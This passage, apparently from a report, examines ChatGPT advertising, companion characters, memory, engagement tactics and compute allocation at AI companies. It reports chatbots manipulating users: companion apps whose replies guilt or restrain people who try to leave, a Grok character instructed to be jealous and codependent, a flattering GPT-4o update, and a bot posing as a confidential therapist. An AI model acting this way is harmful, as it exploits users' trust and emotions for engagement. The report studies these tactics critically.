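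The reported goal for 2030, $100 billion a year, is twice OpenAI's present annualised revenue from all sources. To reach it from $2 billion or $3 billion, ad revenue would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for four years. A company that believes this forecast has much more reason to build products around advertising than a 4% share suggests. Weak recent results may add to that incentive. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

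### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described the machinery behind its ads in an engineering post in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives an account of the process, which runs roughly as follows when a user asks about, say, hotels in Lisbon:

1. **Retrieval.** The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It then looks for ads whose own numbers are close to these.
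2. **Nomination.** A language model that OpenAI has post-trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidate ads.
3. **Checks.** Other components test each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. They also apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.
4. **Auction.** A separate auction tool decides the placement and the price. The language model does not.
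5. **Display.** A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. ChatGPT shows the surviving ad below its reply, with a neutral introduction that a different model writes.

The help page describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual form of such an auction, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The bidder with the highest result wins and pays just enough to match the runner-up. Suppose one hotel chain bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their results are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second chain wins despite its lower bid. It pays 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50, if the user clicks.

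How well weighting bids by relevance protects users depends on what relevance measures. OpenAI says the system aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. If relevance only predicted how likely people are to click, multiplying it by the bid would pick the ad with the highest expected revenue for OpenAI. A measure that also counted whether people were satisfied with what they bought would favour different ads.

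### What the separation guarantees

The services, models and code that choose ads are separate from those that write ChatGPT's answers, so a fault in the ad system does not delay a reply. The separation also rules out the auctions described earlier in which advertisers bid to change a sentence or amplify a brand inside the model. A hotel chain can buy the space below an answer about Lisbon, but its bid cannot affect the answer.

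The ad system does use information from the conversation to determine which ads are suitable. OpenAI says it can also draw on context from the person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on the country and the user's settings. A better record of a user's interests can therefore raise ad revenue even if it never affects an answer. This gives the company a commercial reason to improve memory and user modelling (inferring and storing a person's traits and preferences).

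OpenAI's Asad Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT, according to Axios. Taken literally, this means that ad results affect neither the model's training nor its individual answers. That is a stronger claim than saying that ads run on separate software, which does not by itself keep ad results out of training. A complete guarantee would also have to rule out using ad results to choose which version of the model to release.

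Ads could also affect training indirectly. If a free user closed the app because of an irritating ad below a good answer, and OpenAI counted early exits against answers, the good answer would get a lower score. The company could prevent this by excluding conversations with ads from its user signals or by correcting for the ads' effect. Keeping the ad system's code separate would not be enough, because a user's exit could still be a reaction to the ad rather than the answer.

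### Ads that hold conversations

The earliest ChatGPT ads were labelled boxes below an answer. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These are harder to compare with ordinary online advertising because a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent that a business sponsors. For example, someone might read ChatGPT's independent comparison of mattresses, click an ad and continue the discussion with a mattress company's agent.

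This is consistent with answer independence, because the agent's replies are not ChatGPT's own answers. But the principle protects users only as long as they remember whether they are talking to ChatGPT or the sponsor's agent. The sponsor wants its agent to sell, and an agent that is better at persuading people in conversation would make more money. Experiments discussed later have measured how much sponsored recommendations in chat change people's choices.

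OpenAI is also automating some ad writing. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes an automated process that can change an advertiser's headline, resize its images, translate its text or adjust where its link leads to make the ad more relevant. If OpenAI measures a headline's relevance by clicks, the process will learn to write headlines that attract clicks.

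The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI turned to two advertising technology companies to find buyers for unsold ad space. This complicates the worry that OpenAI will try to prolong conversations, because longer conversations mostly create more ad space, and OpenAI already has more than it can sell. It would gain more from extra advertisers or better matching, which may be why so many of its announcements concern new countries, sales partners and measurement tools. The incentive to prolong conversations would grow if demand caught up.

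Some of that demand comes through Amazon. Hale (2026), in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*, reported in September that ChatGPT's ad space was opening to Amazon's advertisers. Scanlon (2026), in *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*, reported in November that Amazon also buys ChatGPT ads for itself while blocking the programs OpenAI uses to read websites. Amazon's position shows why keeping answers independent of ads could cost OpenAI money. A retailer that ChatGPT already recommends for free has less reason to buy an ad, so OpenAI could in principle earn more by making its unpaid recommendations less useful to shops. Search engine companies have long had the same incentive.

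### Other companies

Goldman (2026) reports in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, two days before OpenAI announced its test of ads in ChatGPT. Google did not promise to keep ads out of Gemini. It was already selling ads alongside the AI-written summaries in its search engine, so it could earn money from AI answers without putting ads in the app. Microsoft, by contrast, shows ads inside Copilot, where a separate system determines when they appear.

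Meta announced in October 2025 that it would begin using people's chats with Meta AI to personalise the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. It said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, such as religion, health and politics, to select ads. A person who chats about hiking may then see ads for boots in a different app. Meta can therefore profit from chats that contain no ads, as long as people keep talking and reveal what they like. This may give it a stronger incentive than OpenAI has to encourage personal conversation, and a rule that only kept ads out of answers would not affect that incentive.

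Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok assistant, told advertisers in August 2025 that he planned to put ads in Grok's answers. He suggested that when a user was trying to solve a problem, an ad for the right product would be ideal. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, started selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, but by February 2026 it was phasing ads out because its executives worried that users would stop trusting the answers.

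Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant Claude free of ads. The commitment covers sponsored links beside conversations, product placements within answers and advertiser influence on what Claude writes. The company argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It said it might change the policy, and promised to explain its reasons if it did.

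Anthropic can afford this promise partly because it earns most of its revenue from businesses and subscribers. Like any subscription company, it still has a reason to please users so that they renew. Under the promise, people who cannot pay get only whatever free service the company chooses to fund.

### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the week ads first appeared in ChatGPT. In a guest essay in the New York Times, she argued that ads based on what users had already told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. People had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, she wrote, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior motive. She did not consider advertising wrong in itself.

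Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because a growing ad business would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned or weakened those promises. She also cited reports that OpenAI was already optimising for daily active users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. If those reports are right, the pressure to increase engagement came before the ads, and ad revenue would add to it.

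She argued that ads and charging everyone were not the only options. For example, businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free access, or an independent body could have binding power over how a company uses conversations for advertising.

OpenAI's published policy partly addresses the privacy concern. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as views and clicks, and users can turn off personalisation. This keeps conversations away from advertisers, but Hitzig's argument also applies to OpenAI, which holds the conversations and can use them to choose ads. OpenAI reported in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" throughout the expansion. That is some evidence against an early backlash, but it doesn't show how the company would behave if keeping a promise became expensive. Ads make up about 4% of revenue, so OpenAI's commitments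 have not yet been tested much.

OpenAI still presented the January principles as its guide when it expanded to 89 countries in October, but it had changed how it ranks ads. In February, OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. The help page now describes an auction that weighs both relevance and bids. The change breaks none of the five principles, but it lets an advertiser with a less relevant product win first place by paying more.

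## Company records: companion characters, memory and messages that bring users back

Companies earn more from both advertising and subscriptions when users keep returning. The large platforms have added features that make this more likely, including characters with personalities, memory of earlier conversations, and messages that the software sends first. Leaked documents and court filings about these products are more explicit than the announcements about ads, and in one case retention is a stated goal. They contain much less about how the companies trained their models.

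### Grok's companions

Elon Musk's company xAI added two animated companion characters to Grok on 14 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* described them as Ani, an anime-style woman, and Rudy, a rude red panda. They came with a SuperGrok subscription, which cost $30 a month. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*, Musk called the release a "soft launch" and hinted that users might later design their own companions.

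A meter beside Ani shows an "affection level". The technology blog KOCPC found that it goes up when the user chats, pays compliments and spends time with the character, and that Ani's replies change as it rises. A Japanese user quoted there had reached level 4 hoping to unlock a lingerie outfit, without success, and complained that only flirting moved the meter. Dating games have long used similar meters. The meter rewards continued use regardless of what xAI has trained the underlying model to do.

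Users soon extracted the written instructions that the app gives the model, and news sites published them. The model's instructions were to play a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. This is good evidence that the possessiveness was intentional, since somebody at xAI wrote it in, but it is little evidence about how the model was trained, because most capable models can play such a part when instructed to.

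*Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), Ferra.ru's Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation and that xAI required staff to hand over their faces and voices as training data to make the character more realistic. Musk's explanation of what companions are for is hard to take entirely seriously. In August 2025 he wrote that AI would overwhelm people's emotional brains, but that he expected it to raise the birth rate because xAI would program it to.

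It is unclear how popular the companions became. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic, but that figure covers all of Grok, not just the companions. By September 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, was promoting another kind of persistent character. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) lists named agents that keep working between sessions and send messages without a prompt. One reports a missing taxi receipt, and another requests approval for a slide deck. Users can check such messages against their own work, so they can more easily tell whether an interruption was worthwhile.

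### Meta's characters and the rules for them

Meta released 28 AI characters in September 2023, some with celebrities' faces, and dropped the celebrity versions within a year. Its next product, AI Studio, lets people make their own characters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the appeal in a 2025 podcast interview, saying that the average American has fewer than three close friends and wants many more. He added that AI would probably not replace in-person friendships.

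Companion characters also have commercial appeal. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reported that users of the companion service Character.AI averaged 80 minutes a day on it, compared with 70 for Instagram, and suggested that such numbers help explain Zuckerberg's interest.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said those passages were erroneous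 and conflicted with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had not enforced its policies consistently.

The rules marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate, and according to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal ones. A contractor who followed the rules would have let a flirtatious answer pass, but this doesn't mean that training rewarded flirtation. In a second article, Reuters cited people familiar with the meetings who said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. If the anonymous accounts are right, the wish for more entertaining characters did count against the restrictions on them.

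In July 2025, Business Insider obtained documents from Alignerr, a contractor helping Meta to train characters that would message users first. According to Alignerr's guidelines, the aim was to provide value to users and improve re-engagement and retention. A character could send such a message only if the user had started the conversation and sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it had to stop if the user ignored its first attempt. In one sample, a character devoted to film music hoped the user was having a harmonious day and asked about new favourite soundtracks. Meta confirmed the test and said that it let people continue exploring topics and have more meaningful conversations.

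Meta was training its characters in a behaviour that it hoped would bring people back, and its engineers have since published how they train such characters on users' reactions. The limits on follow-up messages show that someone had considered the risk of pestering users. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend access to the characters worldwide for teenagers, but not adults, until it had a new version with parental controls.

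### Memory in general assistants

A chat model on its own starts every conversation with no information about the user. OpenAI began testing a memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and greatly extended it in April 2025. One part of the memory is a list of short notes, such as "is vegetarian" or "has a daughter starting school", which ChatGPT saves when the user asks or when the detail seems useful. The other draws more broadly on the user's past conversations, including details that nobody asked it to save.

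Both parts add stored information to the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model itself. A request for dinner ideas, for example, arrives with the note about vegetarianism. Users can delete notes, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that does not use it.

Other companies have built similar systems. Google's Gemini can also consult a person's email, photos and searches if that person gives permission. Anthropic added memory to Claude for subscribers in 2025 and let them import memories from rival assistants or export their own.

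Memory helps users. For example, someone with a chronic illness who has spent a year telling an assistant about symptoms, medicines and side effects doesn't have to repeat any of it, and the advice takes account of what has already failed. But if a rival releases a model that is better at medicine, they would have to explain everything again to use it, which economists call a switching cost. Exporting the assistant's notes reduces it, although a short list may miss much of what the assistant could find in hundreds of old conversations.

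When customers find it hard to switch, a subscription company benefits as much as one that sells ads, since either can let its service get slightly worse without losing them. Return visits also become harder to interpret, because after a year of use people may keep coming back to an assistant that is no longer the best one for them.

### Assistants that write first

In September 2025, OpenAI released Pulse to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. Overnight, Pulse chooses and researches topics based on the user's saved memories, recent chats and feedback, as well as their email and calendar if they connect them. In the morning it shows a short set of cards, which might include ideas for a coming trip or a next step toward a goal the user has mentioned.

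OpenAI made each day's set of Pulse cards finite and said it did not want people to scroll endlessly. The limit addresses a common complaint about social media, but a new set each day still gives people a reason to open the app daily. The first users paid a flat fee and saw no ads, so OpenAI stood to gain from renewals rather than from long sessions. In December 2025, Altman told staff to delay work on Pulse and on advertising while they improved ChatGPT itself, according to press reports about an internal memo.

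Unprompted messages vary a good deal in their value to users. Most people would want to hear that their flight has been cancelled, while the question about soundtracks mainly benefits the company, which wants the conversation to resume. A retention metric counts both as successes if the user opens the app.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving just as they are about to go. In the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in about 12% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 23% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Goodbyes were more likely in longer conversations.

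The researchers then said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the user's side of a brief chat. After four exchanges the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the reply. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

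The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 paid participants talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random, five manipulative and one neutral, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies (the neutral one was worded more coolly than before) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

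| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
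| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fell into two categories.)

The promise of one more thing produced over 15 times as many messages as the neutral reply. The ratio is high partly because hardly anyone stayed after the neutral reply. The difference in time was about 80 seconds. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user said again that they wanted to leave, often politely. One participant assured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". In a further experiment with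 1,160 people, the promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Clingy and controlling replies made people want to quit the app. Replies that promised one more thing kept people longest and had no detectable effect on whether they wanted to quit, so a company that tracked both engagement and complaints would have reason to keep using such replies. Worries about reputation may therefore restrain companies less than hoped, at least when users don't resent the tactic. But the ratings come from people who read a single exchange, and someone who got the same promise every night might soon tire of it.

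The audit cannot show why the apps reply this way. A company might write such replies into a character's instructions, as xAI did with Ani's jealousy, or training on engagement might produce them. A model playing a character in a melodrama might also produce them without either. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, some of which may well have been written as possessive. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave, but the rates are poor evidence of which companies train for engagement. Chai's developers have published research on training chatbots for longer conversations, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five.

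### Character.AI's two hours a day

Few consumer apps have held users' attention as well as Character.AI, where people talk to millions of characters made by other users. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a sworn statement by Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams. The service had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about two hours a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

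That revenue comes to 44 cents per monthly user. If all 12 million had spent two hours on the service every day, it would have earned less than one cent per hour of use. If only a quarter of them had been active on a typical day, it would have earned about three cents per hour.

Serving those hours was expensive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures from the news site 404 Media, reports that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent an average of $7 million a month, still more than it earned in its best month.

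The company tried to raise income and cut costs at the same time. It introduced ads in mid-2025, and monthly ad revenue grew fivefold in 13 months. It also stopped developing its own models from scratch and began post-training open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. In May 2026, 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reported that the company had replaced several models users liked. One user found the new model generic and said it narrated action but seldom took part in the dialogue. Pressure for revenue seems to have made the characters less absorbing, because absorbing characters cost too much to run. Adams gave cost as the reason for changing models, but this doesn't show what the company rewarded in post-training.

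Besides its financial problems, Character.ai faced lawsuits from families who alleged that its chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and self-harm. From October 2025 it restricted and then ended open-ended chats for under-18s. An earlier chief executive had reported 20 million monthly users and 80 minutes of use a day. Adams did not say whether his figures predate the restrictions, so the comparison does not establish that casual users left and devoted ones stayed. He blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company also told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

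The bankruptcy is strong evidence that attention alone does not produce profit, but it applies less to companies with an established advertising business. Character.AI had sold ads for little more than a year and relied on outside networks to supply them, whereas Meta has its own advertisers and can use chats to target their ads. Meta or Google can also fund an unprofitable chatbot for years with income from other products.

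The company announced the result of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million, about 3% of the 2023 valuation, for the app, the brand and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the bid was cash and that the app had 21 million user accounts, so the buyer is paying little more than a dollar in cash per account. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has yet to approve either sale and will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

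Users' chat histories would go to the new owner along with the app. The company says this will let people keep their characters and conversations, and that the buyer will receive no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had a right to the data. He cites a filing in which the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia describe a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

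## Spending records: computing power and staff for consumer products

A popular consumer product can use chips and engineers that a company might have put to other work. Showing that this happened requires evidence that one project gained resources and another specific project lost them. Growth in the company's total resources is not enough to show this. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its planned spending on computing by more than $250 billion between February and July. Every project in the company could grow on that budget, including safety research.

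The clearest admitted case of diversion followed OpenAI's release of an image generator in March 2025. The generator went viral, and OpenAI did not have enough chips to meet demand. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a video that the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes the remarks and treats them partly as an excuse for falling behind Google. Brockman was also arguing for more data centres, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. He did not say which research lost chips, how many, or for how long.

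### Sora

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025. Users typed a description to generate a short video, which could feature their own face, and shared it in a social feed. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week. Jin and Toonkel (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* that it peaked at about a million users, fell to fewer than 500,000 and lost roughly $1 million a day. OpenAI announced the app's closure in March 2026, and the product became unavailable on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

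Sacra's *OpenAI reallocates GPUs to coding and enterprise* puts Sora's computing costs much higher, at about $15 million a day. It also says that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time. At $1.50 an hour, roughly the going rate for a long chip rental in 2025, each clip would have cost $1. Users would then have had to make 15 million clips a day, or 15 each even at the app's peak. One clip each is easier to believe, so the Journal's figure of $1 million a day is probably closer to the cost of running the app, though it may leave out the cost of training video models. That figure comes to $365 million a year, about 2% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on computing in 2025.

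OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard how the company divides its chips between teams. According to Jin and Toonkel, the amount that went to Sora surprised some of them, because video earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. That suggests other teams wanted the chips, but it does not show which other work, if any, shrank.

The transfer of resources out of Sora is better documented. OpenAI cancelled a training run for a new video model and moved chips to coding and business products. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quoted Altman as explaining that the company had to concentrate its computing on automated researchers and companies. The Sora team went to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. OpenAI therefore moved resources from a product built around engagement to work it expected to be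 more valuable, and nobody named safety research as a beneficiary. The change may not last, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that the company wanted to bring Sora back.

### Vibes and Meta's advertising models

Meta released Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, a few days before the Sora app. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* noted that Vibes was apparently still running when OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora. Meta does not disclose how it allocates its chips, so outsiders cannot tell how many Vibes uses.

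The models that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram certainly use far more computing power. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Meta had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, running at the end of 2025, and that about half of them served its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That leaves more than 800,000 for choosing posts and ads and for similar work, nearly half as many as OpenAI had in total. The estimate is rough, and the lab's share could be anywhere from 33% to 81%.

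This is a very large allocation to advertising and engagement, but it is poor evidence that Meta diverted computing power from its AI lab. Meta had advertising and engagement systems long before it set up the lab, and they support an ad business worth over $200 billion a year, which also pays for the lab's chips. Any recent shift has probably been towards the lab. In early 2025 Meta expected to put most of that year's capital spending into its core business, but it then recruited heavily for the lab, and Zuckerberg promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls it plausible that the balance has since shifted towards the lab. The lab's half also includes the chips that run Meta's chatbots, so not all of it goes to research.

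### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained users, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" for ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed work on advertising, shopping agents and Pulse, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* describes daily calls and temporary moves between teams. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to handle a wider range of questions.

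This meets the test for diversion, but advertising was among the projects delayed. OpenAI was apparently more worried about losing users to rivals than about missing a few months of ad income. The delay was short, since the first ads appeared in ChatGPT ten weeks later.

The memo is less reassuring about engagement. Personalisation makes an assistant more useful and harder to leave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that work on autonomous agents would also be delayed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman also urged better use of user signals, the kind of data that had contributed to a flattering GPT-4o update earlier that year. If so, he wanted users' reactions to count for more in training even while he put ads on hold, and competition for users was enough of a reason to do so.

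### How OpenAI divides its computing

Sora and the memo were single episodes, but a steady drift towards consumer products might show up in how much of OpenAI's computing power goes to serving users rather than to research and training. There are two estimates for 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses reported figures and finds a roughly even split. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, uses audited accounts to give OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main supplier at the time.

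| Year | Research and training | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Epoch AI, from investor documents of September 2024 that included projections |
| 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI, published September 2026 |
| 2025 | $10.6 billion (64%) | $6.0 billion (36%) | Zitron, payments to Microsoft only |

The estimates for 2025 disagree partly because OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, and Microsoft's research charges may cover more than computing. In both estimates, research's share of spending fell as spending on serving users grew faster. Spending on research and training still rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion on Epoch AI's figures, and to more than $10 billion on Zitron's, so researchers had more computing at the end of the period.

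"Serving users" also includes both a person talking to ChatGPT for company and a bank's engineers generating code, and neither source separates them. The old proportions may no longer hold, since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. For Meta, the available estimate separates the AI lab from the ad and content systems, but it does not divide the lab's chips between research and serving users.

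### Staff and safety research

OpenAI has hired senior staff who had worked at large consumer platforms. Fidji Simo, who joined in 2025 to run its applications, had led the Facebook app and then Instacart, a grocery service that sells advertising. The same year, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests, and gave its founder, a former Facebook engineer, a senior role in product engineering. Jin and Toonkel report that Altman also asked Parag Agrawal, a former chief executive of Twitter, to advise informally on a social media project.

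These people know how to build products that hold attention, but their careers are a poor guide to what they do next. Futurism's *Slopped Out* quotes a memo in which Simo told employees to avoid "distracting side quests", and Sora was soon among the projects cut. Meta, an advertising company, was meanwhile recruiting people to build more capable models, and Zuckerberg approached dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers in 2025.

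Figures for safety research are scarce. The accounts Zitron describes have a single line for research and development, $19.2 billion in 2025, which does not list safety separately. The best-known public figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on the control of AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. The team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

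Leike's account comes closer than any of the three cases to what critics of engagement revenue fear, because it names safety as the loser. But he did not say which products took the chips, and OpenAI had no ads at the time. The promise was also smaller than it sounds. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 at about 103,000 H100 equivalents. A fifth of that is about 21,000, or 1.2% of what the company had two years later. ("Secured" may have included chips that had not yet arrived, which would make the promise larger.)

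At the meeting where OpenAI told staff it was ending Sora, it also moved oversight of safety from Altman to Mark Chen, its chief research officer. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), citing The Information, says the change was meant to free Altman to raise money and secure computing power. The change could leave safety better or worse funded.

### The pull of coding, and who pays for research

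Several developers earn more from business customers than from advertising, and this has probably influenced where their chips go more than ads have. Anthropic has no ads, and its annual revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 as demand for coding and agents surged. Ads bring in about 4% of OpenAI's revenue. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company gives computing power to whatever drives the most long-term economic value, and by that standard Sora was unlikely to get priority over a coding product.

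Even consumer products can be too expensive to promote. Forlini (2026) reported in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that OpenAI had likewise called its personal agents, Dots, "compute heavy".

Business income does not necessarily favour safety. Demand for secure code rewards some skills that reduce risk, but more capable agents also bring new dangers. A safety team can also lose chips to a coding product as easily as to a video app.

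OpenAI answers the charge of diversion with Friar's argument that revenue pays for more computing, which the company also calls a "compute flywheel". The 2025 accounts do not directly support this. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion and spent $7.5 billion on delivering its services and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, which left it about $0.2 billion short before any research spending. Investors covered the $19.2 billion research bill, partly because ChatGPT had so many users, so consumer products may have helped to pay for research by attracting capital.

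### How much computing ads can buy

Suppose OpenAI earns $2 billion a year from ads, its run rate before the holiday season, and spends all of it on renting chips. Long-term rentals cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100 equivalent per hour in August 2025, and prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so this estimate uses $2 per hour. Renting one for a full year (8,760 hours) then costs $17,520.

$2 billion ÷ $17,520 ≈ 114,000 chips.

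That is about 7% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It is also more than Epoch AI's highest estimate for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5, which was 100,000 H100s for less than half a year. Ad income on this scale could make a significant difference to a research programme.

Most of the ad revenue will probably never be spent on training. OpenAI has to pay for ad sales staff and for the systems that choose the ads, and it says it runs ads to fund free access. If those costs took three-quarters of the money, the remainder would rent about 29,000 chips. If serving free users cost more than the ads brought in, nothing would be left. At the reported 2030 goal of $100 billion a year, the same calculation gives 5.7 million chips before costs, more than three times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

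### What outsiders can infer from budgets

Outsiders can tell from these records that computing power was scarce enough for OpenAI to take it from one team and give it to another. They can sometimes tell which team gained, usually because an executive said so or an employee leaked it, but the amounts are mostly missing. The spending categories do not help much either, because a researcher who trains a model to be more engaging counts as research, and a safety filter that runs on every conversation probably counts as serving users.

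OpenAI's internal dashboard holds much of the missing evidence. If the company published how many chips each team had in the months before and after a major launch, outsiders could see which teams gave up chips. They would also need staff numbers, because some safety work, such as reading a model's answers for signs of deception, takes many people and few chips.

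## Field experiments: advertising text trained on clicks and sales

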